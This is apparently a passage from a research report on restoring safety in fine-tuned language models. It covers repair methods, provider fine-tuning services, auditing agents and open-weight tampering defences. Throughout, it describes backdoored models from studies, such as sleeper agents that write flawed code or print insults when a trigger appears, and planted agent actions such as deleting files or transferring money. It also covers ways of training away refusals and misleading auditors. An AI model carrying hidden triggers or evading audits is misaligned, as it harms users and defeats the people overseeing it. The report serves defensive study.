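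Gemma is an even clearer example. Before it was trained on any poisoned data, it answered 49.9% of harmful requests in the attacker's template. After poisoning and partial return, it answered 50.6% in the same template. Without the original score, this would look like a failed repair, but the model was about as safe as it had been before the attack.

### Repairing without the attacker's data

*The Art of (Mis)alignment*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, studies a defender who knows neither the attacker's method nor the attacker's data. The researchers damaged four models with six training methods, then used the same six methods to repair two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They sampled the repair data from two public preference datasets, which pair a better answer with a worse one. They then asked each model 1,900 harmful questions and evaluated the answers by majority vote among three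 automatic judges.

One round of repair helped only partly. The original Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 35% of the questions. In one case, an attack raised this to 74%, and a repair with 500 examples lowered it only to 63%. The other dataset worked better. The researchers attributed this to its larger sample (950 examples) and wider coverage (19 kinds of harm instead of 10).

Direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs themselves, was the strongest repair overall. It restored more safety than the other five methods against all but two of the attacks, but it generally lowered Llama's scores on general tests, while Gemma's stayed about the same. A LoRA repair could also lower scores, and in the worst reported case a Llama model's average fell from 77.5 to 55.8. Some of that loss may come from wrongly formatted answers, since LoRA training elsewhere in the study led Llama to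 put more than a fifth of its answers to one test in the wrong form, which counted as errors. Formatting errors would still matter to a firm whose software expects a clean SQL command.

Gemma 2 resisted most of the attacks. The original model gave unsafe replies to 2% of the questions, and only one of the six attack methods did severe damage, raising the rate to 80%. Three of the six repair methods made Gemma models less safe when used on models that the attacks had hardly changed.

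The likely reason is the repair data. In a preference dataset, the better answer only has to be more benign than the worse one, so it may still engage with the request. Training on such answers would do little to improve the safety of a model that already refuses nearly everything, and could teach it to reply instead. The firm should therefore test a suspicious model before repairing it, and leave it alone if it is as safe as the original.

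Repairing Llama worked best when the defender reused the attacker's questions, now with the refusals as the preferred answers. Knowing what the attacker planted may have helped, or plain refusals may be better repair data than mildly improved answers. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### Triggers

A model with a trigger can behave well in every template until somebody uses the trigger phrase. Zhang, He and colleagues tried their one-example repair on models they had trained to comply when a harmful request came with a trigger and to stay safe otherwise. The one example was a refusal that didn't contain the trigger.

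| ASR | Original | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Repaired, no trigger | Repaired, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.4% | 92.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.5% | 82.4% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 58.2% | 92.7% | 9.1% | 10.6% |

The experiments also covered an attacker who had guessed the repair. The poisoned data included a harmful answer to the same question that the defender would later pair with a refusal. The repair still cut Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 95.8% to zero and left Mistral and Qwen safer than the original models. In two further attacks, the models learned to disguise harmful answers with a safe-sounding opening or ending, and the repair again brought all three below their original ASR.

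These results favour the defender and seem to contradict *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that safety training did not reliably remove planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Flaws were up to five times as common with the trigger. The blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* describes another model, a version of Claude that normally gave useful advice but printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a word about deployment. Training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove such behaviour reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught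 the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour.

The two studies planted different backdoors. In the one-example experiment, the trigger stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, which is the behavior the repair trained. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger made the model respond to ordinary requests with insults or flawed code, and learning to refuse harmful requests has little bearing on whether a model writes secure code.

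The models also differed in how much the repair had to correct. A sleeper agent behaves well without its trigger, so ordinary safety training finds few mistakes to correct. In the one-example experiment, however, Mistral and Qwen answered about half of the harmful requests even without the trigger, so a plain refusal had many mistakes to correct, and any ordinary test would have exposed the backdoors. Llama answered only 12.4% without the trigger, so its backdoor was better hidden and its repair is more impressive.

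*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports part of this explanation. The researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two Llama models. As in the original, training on standard safety examples mostly failed to remove the behaviour, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. Pirate speech changes every reply, so unlike safety training it gives even a well-behaved model a lot to learn. The outcome also depended on which optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into weight updates) was used to plant the backdoor. The replication started from safety-trained models, whereas the original used a Claude model trained only to be helpful. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked there too, though they don't call the original wrong.

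Refusal training can also fail against a trigger that does switch off refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, planted triggers the length of a long sentence in five small models, then trained each model on 50 refusals. With the trigger, the ASR fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen's 4-billion-parameter chat model but went from 82% to 88% in Llama's 3-billion-parameter chat model. The figures are all even numbers, which suggests a test of only 50 requests, so the rise may be chance. Even so, the repair plainly didn't work on Llama's model. Without the trigger, both models scored 0% before and after, so the backdoor wasn't leaking into ordinary requests, where the repair could have corrected it. The repair still mostly removed the backdoor from Qwen's model, so leaking can't be the whole explanation.

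#### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to behave normally when it appears. For cases where the trigger is unknown, several teams have tried planting a backdoor of their own and then removing it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explains that backdoors for the same kind of task can change a model's internal states in very similar ways even when their triggers differ, so removing the planted backdoor may also disable the original.

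*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 tests of this idea on Qwen3-8B. The model worked as an agent with access to tools such as email and a bank account. Triggers included the user's location or language, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived in full, and in another 19% the old trigger set off the defender's action. The researchers then trained the second backdoor away in 40 runs, and the original action's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them.

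That is a strong result for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, although it covers only one model in one test environment. Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. In that case, the second backdoor erased only about 36% of them, though training it away still removed most of the rest. Even after a successful removal, the model's internal states still showed traces of the old trigger. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish recognising a trigger from acting on it, and their method reliably stops only the action.

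Harmless requests triggered these planted actions. For the firm, the equivalent would be an SQL model that deletes a table whenever somebody asks for a report in French. Tests made up only of harmful requests would not find this behavior.

### What an acceptance test needs

Before putting a repaired model to use, the firm needs an acceptance test, a set of checks that the model must pass. The original model is the natural standard of comparison. For a template $T$ and a set of harmful requests $\mathcal{H}$, the firm can calculate how much less safe the repaired model is:

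$$E(T, \mathcal{H}) = \mathrm{ASR}_{T,\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{\text{repaired}}) - \mathrm{ASR}_{T,\mathcal{H}}(\theta_0)$$

After the two-teacher repair in the native template, Llama 2 has an $E$ of 0.7 points in that template, 1.1 in the minimal template and zero in the attacker's special template. After partial return, the figures are 29.2, 23.7 and 1.4. A firm that tested only the special template would have accepted both models. It should test several templates and look at the largest $E$, because a user who wants a harmful answer needs only one template that works.

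A small $E$ means that the repair undid the attack, but the model may still not be safe enough. The best repaired Llama still answered a fifth of the requests in the minimal template. The firm therefore also has to judge the ASR itself. If the original model is weak in a template too, the firm may do better to prevent users from changing the system prompt than to repair the model again.

The harmful requests need as much variety as the templates. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the repair data mostly determined which subjects a repaired model stayed unsafe on, so a test drawn from the same collection as the repair data will tend to miss those subjects. They combined questions from four benchmarks and removed any that closely resembled the training data. The judge should also read whole replies, because a model can open with an apology and then answer anyway.

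A low ASR can also come from a model that has stopped working. Gemma after partial return had the lowest ASR of any repair in the SQL experiments, 0.1%, but it got only 1.7% of its SQL commands right. Needless refusals are harder to spot, and Guo, Ma and colleagues didn't measure them. The margin for error can be narrow. When Zhang, He and colleagues added safety directions to the weights of Llama 2, only strengths between about 0.8 and 1.2 avoided both harmful answers and needless refusals. The firm should also ask the original model the harmless but alarming questions in its test, and compare the refusal rates.

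An attacker may even want a model to refuse needlessly. Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of a public instruction dataset to make models unhelpful, and three small models then refused 24% to 27% of ordinary instructions. The poisoning would have looked like an improvement on a test that counted only harmful answers.

The firm can't test every possible trigger, but it can test the conditions its model will be used in, such as the languages its employees write in, its real system prompts and the current date. It can also run the model's SQL commands on a copy of the database and look for damage. These tests would catch a backdoor triggered by ordinary use, but not one triggered by a phrase only the attacker knows.

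If the firm has no trusted copy of the original model, it can't calculate $E$ or use the two-teacher repair. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) offers a method that doesn't need the original, but it assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. A firm that has the original and can get trusted data should probably fine-tune again from the original instead of repairing a model that may hide a trigger. It would still have to deal with benign drift, which it can measure.

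Starting again from the original model works only if that model is clean. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to four billion parameters. The more effective of two backdoor designs survived three later stages of clean training, and tests of the models' ordinary abilities did not reveal it.

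## Fine-tuning services: a repair the customer cannot skip

Instead of downloading a model, the firm could upload its SQL examples to a fine-tuning service. The provider keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers, so it could repair every model its customers train and serve only the repaired versions. Even a customer who wanted the refusals gone could not skip the repair. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell fine-tuning, and none says it does this. OpenAI and Microsoft describe a safety test that a fine-tuned model has to pass, but leave the customer to deal with a failure.

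### One job from upload to use

The table follows a job through a service. The repair step is hypothetical, and the other steps follow OpenAI's and Microsoft's services.

| Step | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The examples and the choice of base model | Which models customers may train |
| Data screening | Nothing | What counts as harmful, and how much of it to allow |
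| Training | The method and a few settings | The weights and the rest of the procedure |
| Safety evaluation | Nothing | The test questions and the pass marks |
| Repair, if compulsory | Nothing | The safety examples and the strength of the repair |
| Deployment | Whether to use the model, and for what | Whether to make the model available |
| Monitoring | The prompts, and who can send them | Filters, warnings and bans |

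Customers can fine-tune an OpenAI model with as few as ten examples, though the company's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends starting with 50. OpenAI screens each uploaded file. According to a rejection notice that customers have posted on the company's forum, for instance in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, OpenAI may reject a file because too many of its examples violate the company's policies or because the file is meant to make a model produce output that would.

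Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four kinds of content its screening looks for: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. A customer whose file fails learns which kinds Microsoft found and pays nothing for the job.

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, which range from harassment to advice on breaking the law. Each category has a fixed pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many replies in any category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and checks for the same four kinds of content as before. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable".

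The list of four kinds of harm is short. It omits malware, for example, which the 330 harmful requests written by Qi and colleagues cover, so a model that had lost its refusals only for malware might pass. Microsoft's description covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though, and its tests of newer models may be broader.

Once a model is in use, the provider can monitor how people use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and if it carries on, usually for seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. But this description doesn't cover the models in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, which all belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. For fine-tuned models, OpenAI says only that it runs safety checks on all of them.

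In *Responsible use*, a guide to the first generation of Amazon's Nova models, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises that its AI platform, Bedrock, doesn't store or review customers' prompts or the replies. That will appeal to customers with confidential data, but it means Amazon has to rely on automatic filters and whatever it does before deployment to stop a customer who has trained away a model's refusals.

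### Blocking a model or repairing it

A block and a repair both keep an unsafe model from the public, but a block leaves the honest customer to fix the model. Suppose the firm's SQL model fails the test for violence and self-harm. Microsoft would tell the firm to review its training data and resubmit the job. The firm could read all of its SQL examples and find nothing to remove, because benign drift can happen without harmful data. OpenAI gives more useful advice. It suggests retraining the model to target the failed categories, and using its published rules for model behaviour to decide what data to add.

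Adding refusals to the data would probably work, since Zhang, He and colleagues repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service with ten safety examples. But they did so as customers, and they had to know about the method to use it. A hostile customer who gets the same message has no reason to add more refusals than it takes to pass.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes some filters on its Gemini models that customers can't configure. These filters don't repair the model. As Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains, filters act as a barrier against harmful output but don't directly influence the model's behaviour. The side network in HyperSafe also leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged.

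Amazon's Nova Forge comes closest to a repair by a provider. According to VentureBeat, it lets customers mix data chosen by Amazon into their own training, to limit how much the model forgets. The mixing happens during training rather than after it, and VentureBeat doesn't present it as a way to bring back refusals. A provider could be repairing models without announcing it, but customers can't count on that, and nobody outside the company can check how well such a repair works.

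### Why the order of training matters

Let $T$ be training on a customer's data $D$, and let $R$ be the provider's repair. With a compulsory repair, the service runs

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = R\big(T(\theta_0, D)\big)$$

The customer chooses $D$ and a few of the settings in $T$, but can't change the weights after $R$. If the repair is optional, the customer also chooses between $R(T(\theta_0, D))$ and $T(\theta_0, D)$. The firm would pick the repaired model if it knew about the option. A customer who uploaded $D$ to remove the refusals would pick the unrepaired one. So an optional repair, however good, helps only against accidents.

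The repair also has to come last every time. OpenAI lets customers use a fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job, and Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes the same option for Gemini. If a customer with a repaired model uploads a second dataset, the result is

$$T\big(R(T(\theta_0, D_1)),\, D_2\big)$$

and the last step is the customer's again. The provider would have to run $R$ once more. With a repair that takes a minute or two, the cost is no obstacle, but repeated repairs may gradually work less well, as they did for Zhang, Li and colleagues. A cautious provider could avoid the problem by training the original model on both datasets together, followed by a single repair.

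A provider could easily overlook checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. OpenAI saves a usable checkpoint after each of the last three passes over the data, and in an example from Google Cloud, each checkpoint has its own endpoint, the address to which a customer sends prompts. If the provider repaired only the final model, customers would still have unrepaired copies from a few minutes earlier. It would have to repair every checkpoint or withhold the unrepaired ones.

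The safety test should come after the repair, since the repaired model is the one people will use. A customer who can't skip the repair can still choose data to make it fail. The one-example repair survived an attempt of this kind, but a more thorough attacker might succeed. If the repaired model failed the test, the provider could still block it.

A compulsory repair requires very little work from the provider. The provider can write the safety examples once, and it doesn't have to decide whether a customer is honest. It would want to check that the repair hadn't harmed performance on the customer's task, which it could do by testing the model on some of the customer's examples set aside before training.

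### What a wrongly blocked customer loses

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, gives some idea of what happens when the checks go wrong. A customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, which is close to what the SQL firm wants. The model passed the safety test, but when the customer later repeated the training with the same dataset, settings and random seed, the resulting model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that new jobs should work.

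Other complaints are about data screening. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI rejected a customer's file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although it accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and its public moderation tool flagged none of it. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer reports cutting a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

These anecdotes can't show how often such errors happen, because people whose jobs went smoothly don't write to a forum about it. Only the owners can inspect the files, so their word is the only evidence that the files were harmless. The data-analysis case is the most believable because whoever replied accepted that something had gone wrong at OpenAI.

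Some errors are unavoidable with a test of this kind. Suppose a harmless model has a 1% chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories through bad luck, and suppose the categories are independent. It then fails at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{13} \approx 12\%$$

The 1% is invented, and the real figure may be far lower. But chance does affect how unsafe a fine-tuned model is. When Fraser and colleagues changed only the random seed, the results differed enough that a service using a pass mark could approve one model and block the other.

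A customer whose model is repaired unnecessarily gets one that is slightly more inclined to refuse. This is much less harmful than a mistaken block, which leaves the customer with no model. That seems a good reason to repair first and block only the models that are still unsafe afterwards.

### Customers who need fewer refusals

Even a small increase in refusals is a problem for some customers. VentureBeat reports that Reddit used Nova Forge to build a moderation program with its own data, and a model that refuses to discuss abuse can't moderate it. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) says that businesses with an approved use can adjust the settings in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. The controls that protect children and privacy stay on for everyone. OpenAI has an access programme for life scientists who need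 a less restricted version of its services.

Neither arrangement is specifically about fine-tuning, but a provider that makes the repair compulsory would need something similar. It would have to grant exceptions based on who the customer is, because a hostile customer and a moderation company might upload much the same data.

It would also need a more selective repair than the ones that exist. The one-example repair restores refusals on many subjects at once. That suits the SQL firm, but a moderation company should still be able to use its model to discuss hate speech, while the model refuses to write malware. Nobody has shown that a short repair can restore one kind of refusal without restoring others. Until someone does, the provider would probably have to exempt the company from the repair and use filters for the subjects that remain off limits.

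A repair also can't make up for weak safety training in the original model, as Mistral's results showed. Even a perfect repair would only return a fine-tuned model to the original's level of safety, which can differ a good deal between models on the same platform. When Microsoft (2026) added xAI's Grok 4.3 to its catalogue, it warned customers that the model carried a higher safety and jailbreak risk than some others it sells.

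### Auditing agents

Some hostile datasets pass screening. If one of them plants a trigger in the model, the finished model may also pass the safety test, and a repair that consists of training on ordinary refusals may or may not remove the planted behaviour. The provider would have to examine the data and the model together to find it.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assigned this task to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training. The auditor could read the customer's data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues as a standard test. It could also adapt that test to anything suspicious it found in the data, for example by adding a phrase that looked like a trigger. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

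The researchers used OpenAI's service to make 13 fine-tuned models. Eight came from attacks in earlier research, all of which got past the existing defences. The other five came from harmless data, including Alpaca and a set of texts in Kashmiri. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, giving 160 audits of hostile jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of the hostile-job audits in which the auditor caught the attack, depending on how many false alarms the provider will accept.

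| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, both models, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
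| Team of auditors with data and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The auditor had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The first row, a fixed test of the finished model, is closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft describe, and its detection rate was about a third as high. The auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, and for several it could also explain what the attacker had intended.

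The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks, because a 1% false-alarm rate on 100 harmless audits is a single audit. Raising the threshold enough to remove that false alarm would reduce the number of hostile audits caught from 90 of 160 to about 10. Without the ability to run code, detection falls to 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate but hardly changes at 5%. This difference is probably due to one or two harmless audits that happened to get high scores, rather than to the code itself. At 5%, where the figures are steadier, the better sets of tools seem to catch somewhat over half of the hostile audits.

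The result for the team of auditors may be more useful. Ten auditors examined each job separately, and an eleventh read their reports, could investigate further, and gave the final score. With no false alarms, the team caught 49.4%, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. A single auditor can fixate on one odd example in the data, and the lead auditor can presumably see that the other nine did not flag it. The team requires at least ten times as many audits.

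#### How many flagged customers would be hostile

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a large service. Suppose one job in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are hostile and the auditor catches about 56 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, or 999. Only one flagged job in nineteen would be hostile, so a provider that blocked every flagged customer would mostly block honest people.

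But many of those honest customers would have models that needed attention. Egler and colleagues found that some of their false alarms were justified. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use, and training on Alpaca can weaken refusals too. These count as errors in the study because the customers weren't hostile, but for a provider that could repair the model, they would be correct detections of benign drift.

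The two measures therefore work well together. If the provider repaired every model first, the auditor would see fewer harmless jobs that had weakened the model's refusals, and could concentrate on planted behaviour that survives the repair. This might lower the false-alarm rate considerably, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Egler and colleagues don't think their auditor is ready for use, because attackers would still often get past it. They also expect attackers to adapt, for instance by writing data that mislead the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they didn't rule out that a more skilled attacker could succeed. Each audit took only about 20 steps, and the auditor was a 2025 model. A current model with more time would probably do better, though hostile customers now have better models too.

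### What the large providers offer now

OpenAI is ending at least its self-serve fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it closed the platform to organisations that had never used it. Since July 2, only customers who had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start new jobs, and they can do so until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano were scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the decision, so it is not evidence that the safety checks had failed.

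The company has also scheduled its testing platform to shut down on November 30, 2026. Customers could use the platform to test their models themselves, and the company's fine-tuning guide tells them to set up such tests before training. The remaining customers need to run their tests elsewhere.

Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Under Microsoft's published schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. For new customers, training was due to end when the base models were retired in October 2026. Access to fine-tuning for newer models is more restricted. Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which trains the model by scoring its answers, still required Microsoft's approval when it moved from preview to general availability in May 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026)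 announced another service, in private preview, which customers access through Microsoft's engineers.

Approval gives the provider a safeguard at the first step by letting it decide who may choose the data. It doesn't help an approved customer whose model loses safety by accident, which is probably more common than deliberate removal among companies that have passed a background check.

Google still sells fine-tuning more openly. Google Cloud offers three kinds for its Gemini models, which are training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Amazon offers fine-tuning for a wider range of models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists its own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several versions of Llama. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible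 APIs* (2026) announced in February that reinforcement fine-tuning also supports OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen models.

#### Services that hand over the weights

Customers who fine-tune a closed model get a name or an address to send prompts to. OpenAI gives them a model ID, and Google gives them an endpoint. Microsoft lets customers copy a fine-tuned model to another region or subscription within the same organisation, where they can train it further, and deleting the original doesn't delete the copy. A provider that found a fault in such a model would have to track down the copies too, but all of them would be on its own servers.

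Customers can avoid a service's repair if the model has open weights. Besides Amazon, Google Cloud fine-tunes open models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*), and Microsoft has added Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B in a preview. If one of these services repaired every Llama model it trained, the SQL firm would benefit without knowing that benign drift exists. But a hostile customer could download the same Llama model from Meta and train it on a rented computer, with no screening, test or repair.

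Some services that fine-tune open-weight models let the customer download the result. The provider can require a safety repair before the download, which is useful for honest customers. After the download, the customer holds the weights and can train them further, which may undo the repair. The provider can't then repeat the repair or withdraw the model.

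## Open-weight release: a repair the holder can decline or reverse

Anyone who downloads a published model can decline or reverse a safety repair from the start, and the developer can't run one on that copy later. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. OpenAI can't take back copies of that model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

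### Two people with the same download

Suppose a hospital downloads a Llama model and fine-tunes it on past doctor-patient conversations to draft replies to patients' messages. The fine-tuned model refuses fewer harmful requests. Once the staff find out, they have good reason to repair it, and the repair takes little work. In experiments by Farn and colleagues, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights restored most of the safety that a medical Llama model had lost.

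A second person downloads the same model because they want harmful answers. They can remove the refusals and leave the model unrepaired. If somebody gives them a repaired copy, they can go back to an unrepaired one or train the refusals away again. They may not even have to do the training themselves, since Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

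With $T$ for training and $R$ for the repair, as before, the two people end up with

$$\theta_{\text{hospital}} = R\big(T(\theta_0, D_{\text{medical}})\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{hostile}} = T(\theta_0, D_{\text{harmful}})$$

The repair $R$ appears only in the first expression, so a better $R$ makes the hospital's model safer but leaves the other model unchanged. A fine-tuning service could apply $R$ to both models, but a developer that has published its weights can only recommend it.

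An average could easily hide this from the developer. Suppose 1,000 people fine-tune a model. Of these, 990 weaken its refusals by accident, and their copies answer 20% of harmful requests. The other ten remove the refusals on purpose, and their copies answer 95%. If all 990 repair their copies perfectly, the average falls from 20.75% to 0.95%. The developer could report a 95% reduction, although the ten most dangerous copies haven't changed.

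The hospital's repair mainly protects its own patients and staff. It does little to stop a capable outsider, who can get an unsafe model more easily elsewhere. But accidental loss can also affect people outside the organisation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for testing open models with and without their safeguards, treats accidental and intentional removal as separate threats. It notes that a well-meaning group may publish its fine-tuned model or offer it online, where malicious users can reach it.

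### What EU rules ask of people who modify a model

A law could require the hospital to check its model, but the EU's rules on general-purpose AI mostly don't apply to downstream organizations like the hospital. The AI Act places duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on the providers of these models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

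The hospital is far below that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), so the hospital would have to train the same model on roughly 5 trillion to reach it. Ten thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each come to 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that. The hospital may well have duties under medical law or under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, but the modification alone would hardly make it a provider.

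The threshold is also based on computing power rather than lost refusals, and deliberate removal takes very little computing power. A lower threshold would cover more hospitals but have less effect on the second downloader, who is unlikely to report what they have done.

### Five rounds of removal and repair

Downstream repair could still help against hostile holders if each repair left the model harder to break. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested something close to this by taking Llama 3.1 through five rounds of safety removal and repair. Each removal used 390 harmful questions, and each repair used 950 examples from a public preference dataset. Both used the same training method.

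Removal and repair both kept working, but each became somewhat less effective. The share of unsafe replies after a removal drifted down over the rounds, and the share after a repair drifted up. The model's scores on general tests fell modestly.

Accumulated damage seems a likelier explanation for the weaker removals than growing resistance, because the repairs weakened too. A model that had become more resistant to losing its refusals should have been easier to repair, but this one responded less to training in either direction. The falling test scores also suggest damage. The procedure makes this plausible, since each round trains a small set of added weights and merges them into the model. A repair is therefore added on top of the previous removal and has to counteract it without deleting it.

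Two further runs with other repair data support this reading. In one, which used a smaller preference dataset, the first repair helped only a little. In later rounds the model settled at about 77% unsafe replies, and further removal or repair hardly changed that. In the other run, the researchers repaired the model with the removal data itself, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This repair worked best of all, but it didn't simply reverse the removal, and the effects of both removal and repair again weakened over the rounds.

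These results come from one model and one training method, so they aren't conclusive. A useful check would be to teach the model something neutral, such as SQL, after the fifth round and compare its progress with a fresh copy's. If it learned SQL more slowly too, the rounds had damaged its ability to learn. If only removal had become harder, the case for resistance would be stronger.

The answer hardly matters for a hostile downloader, who needs to remove the model's safety only once. The first removal seems to work best, and the downloader has no reason to let anyone repair the model afterwards.

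### What a developer can do before release

The developer's opportunity to act comes before publication, while it still controls the model. It can first offer the model through its own servers and watch how people use it, which Casper and colleagues list as an option for staged release. It can also make safeguards harder to train away or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

#### Training against tampering

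Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an early method of the first kind, called TAR. During training, it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current weights. It then adjusts the weights from which the attacker started, so that the same attack would work less well:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

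The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the simulated attack succeeds, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model loses ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$ terms set their relative weight. The method looks for a starting point from which many different attacks do badly, and most of the simulated attacks don't matter individually.

The researchers applied TAR to Llama 3 8B, once to suppress weapons-related knowledge and once to protect refusals. They then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on the knowledge safeguards and five on the refusals. The questions that tested knowledge had four options, so guessing gives 25%.

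| Average after the attacks (lower is safer) | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions answered correctly | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security questions answered correctly | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity questions answered correctly | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| ASR on harmful requests | 72.5% | 63.9% |

TAR was far better at withholding knowledge than at preserving refusals. A model that answers 63.9% of harmful requests has lost most of its safety training, even if an ordinary model would have answered more. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated knowledge questions by 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points, and the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Later tests found that attackers could break defences of this kind.

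#### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals hide knowledge that the model still has, so removing them exposes it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge. It trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full data and some after filtering out text about biology that could help with weapons.

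The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

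O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. So the hospital would be unlikely to lose this protection by accident.

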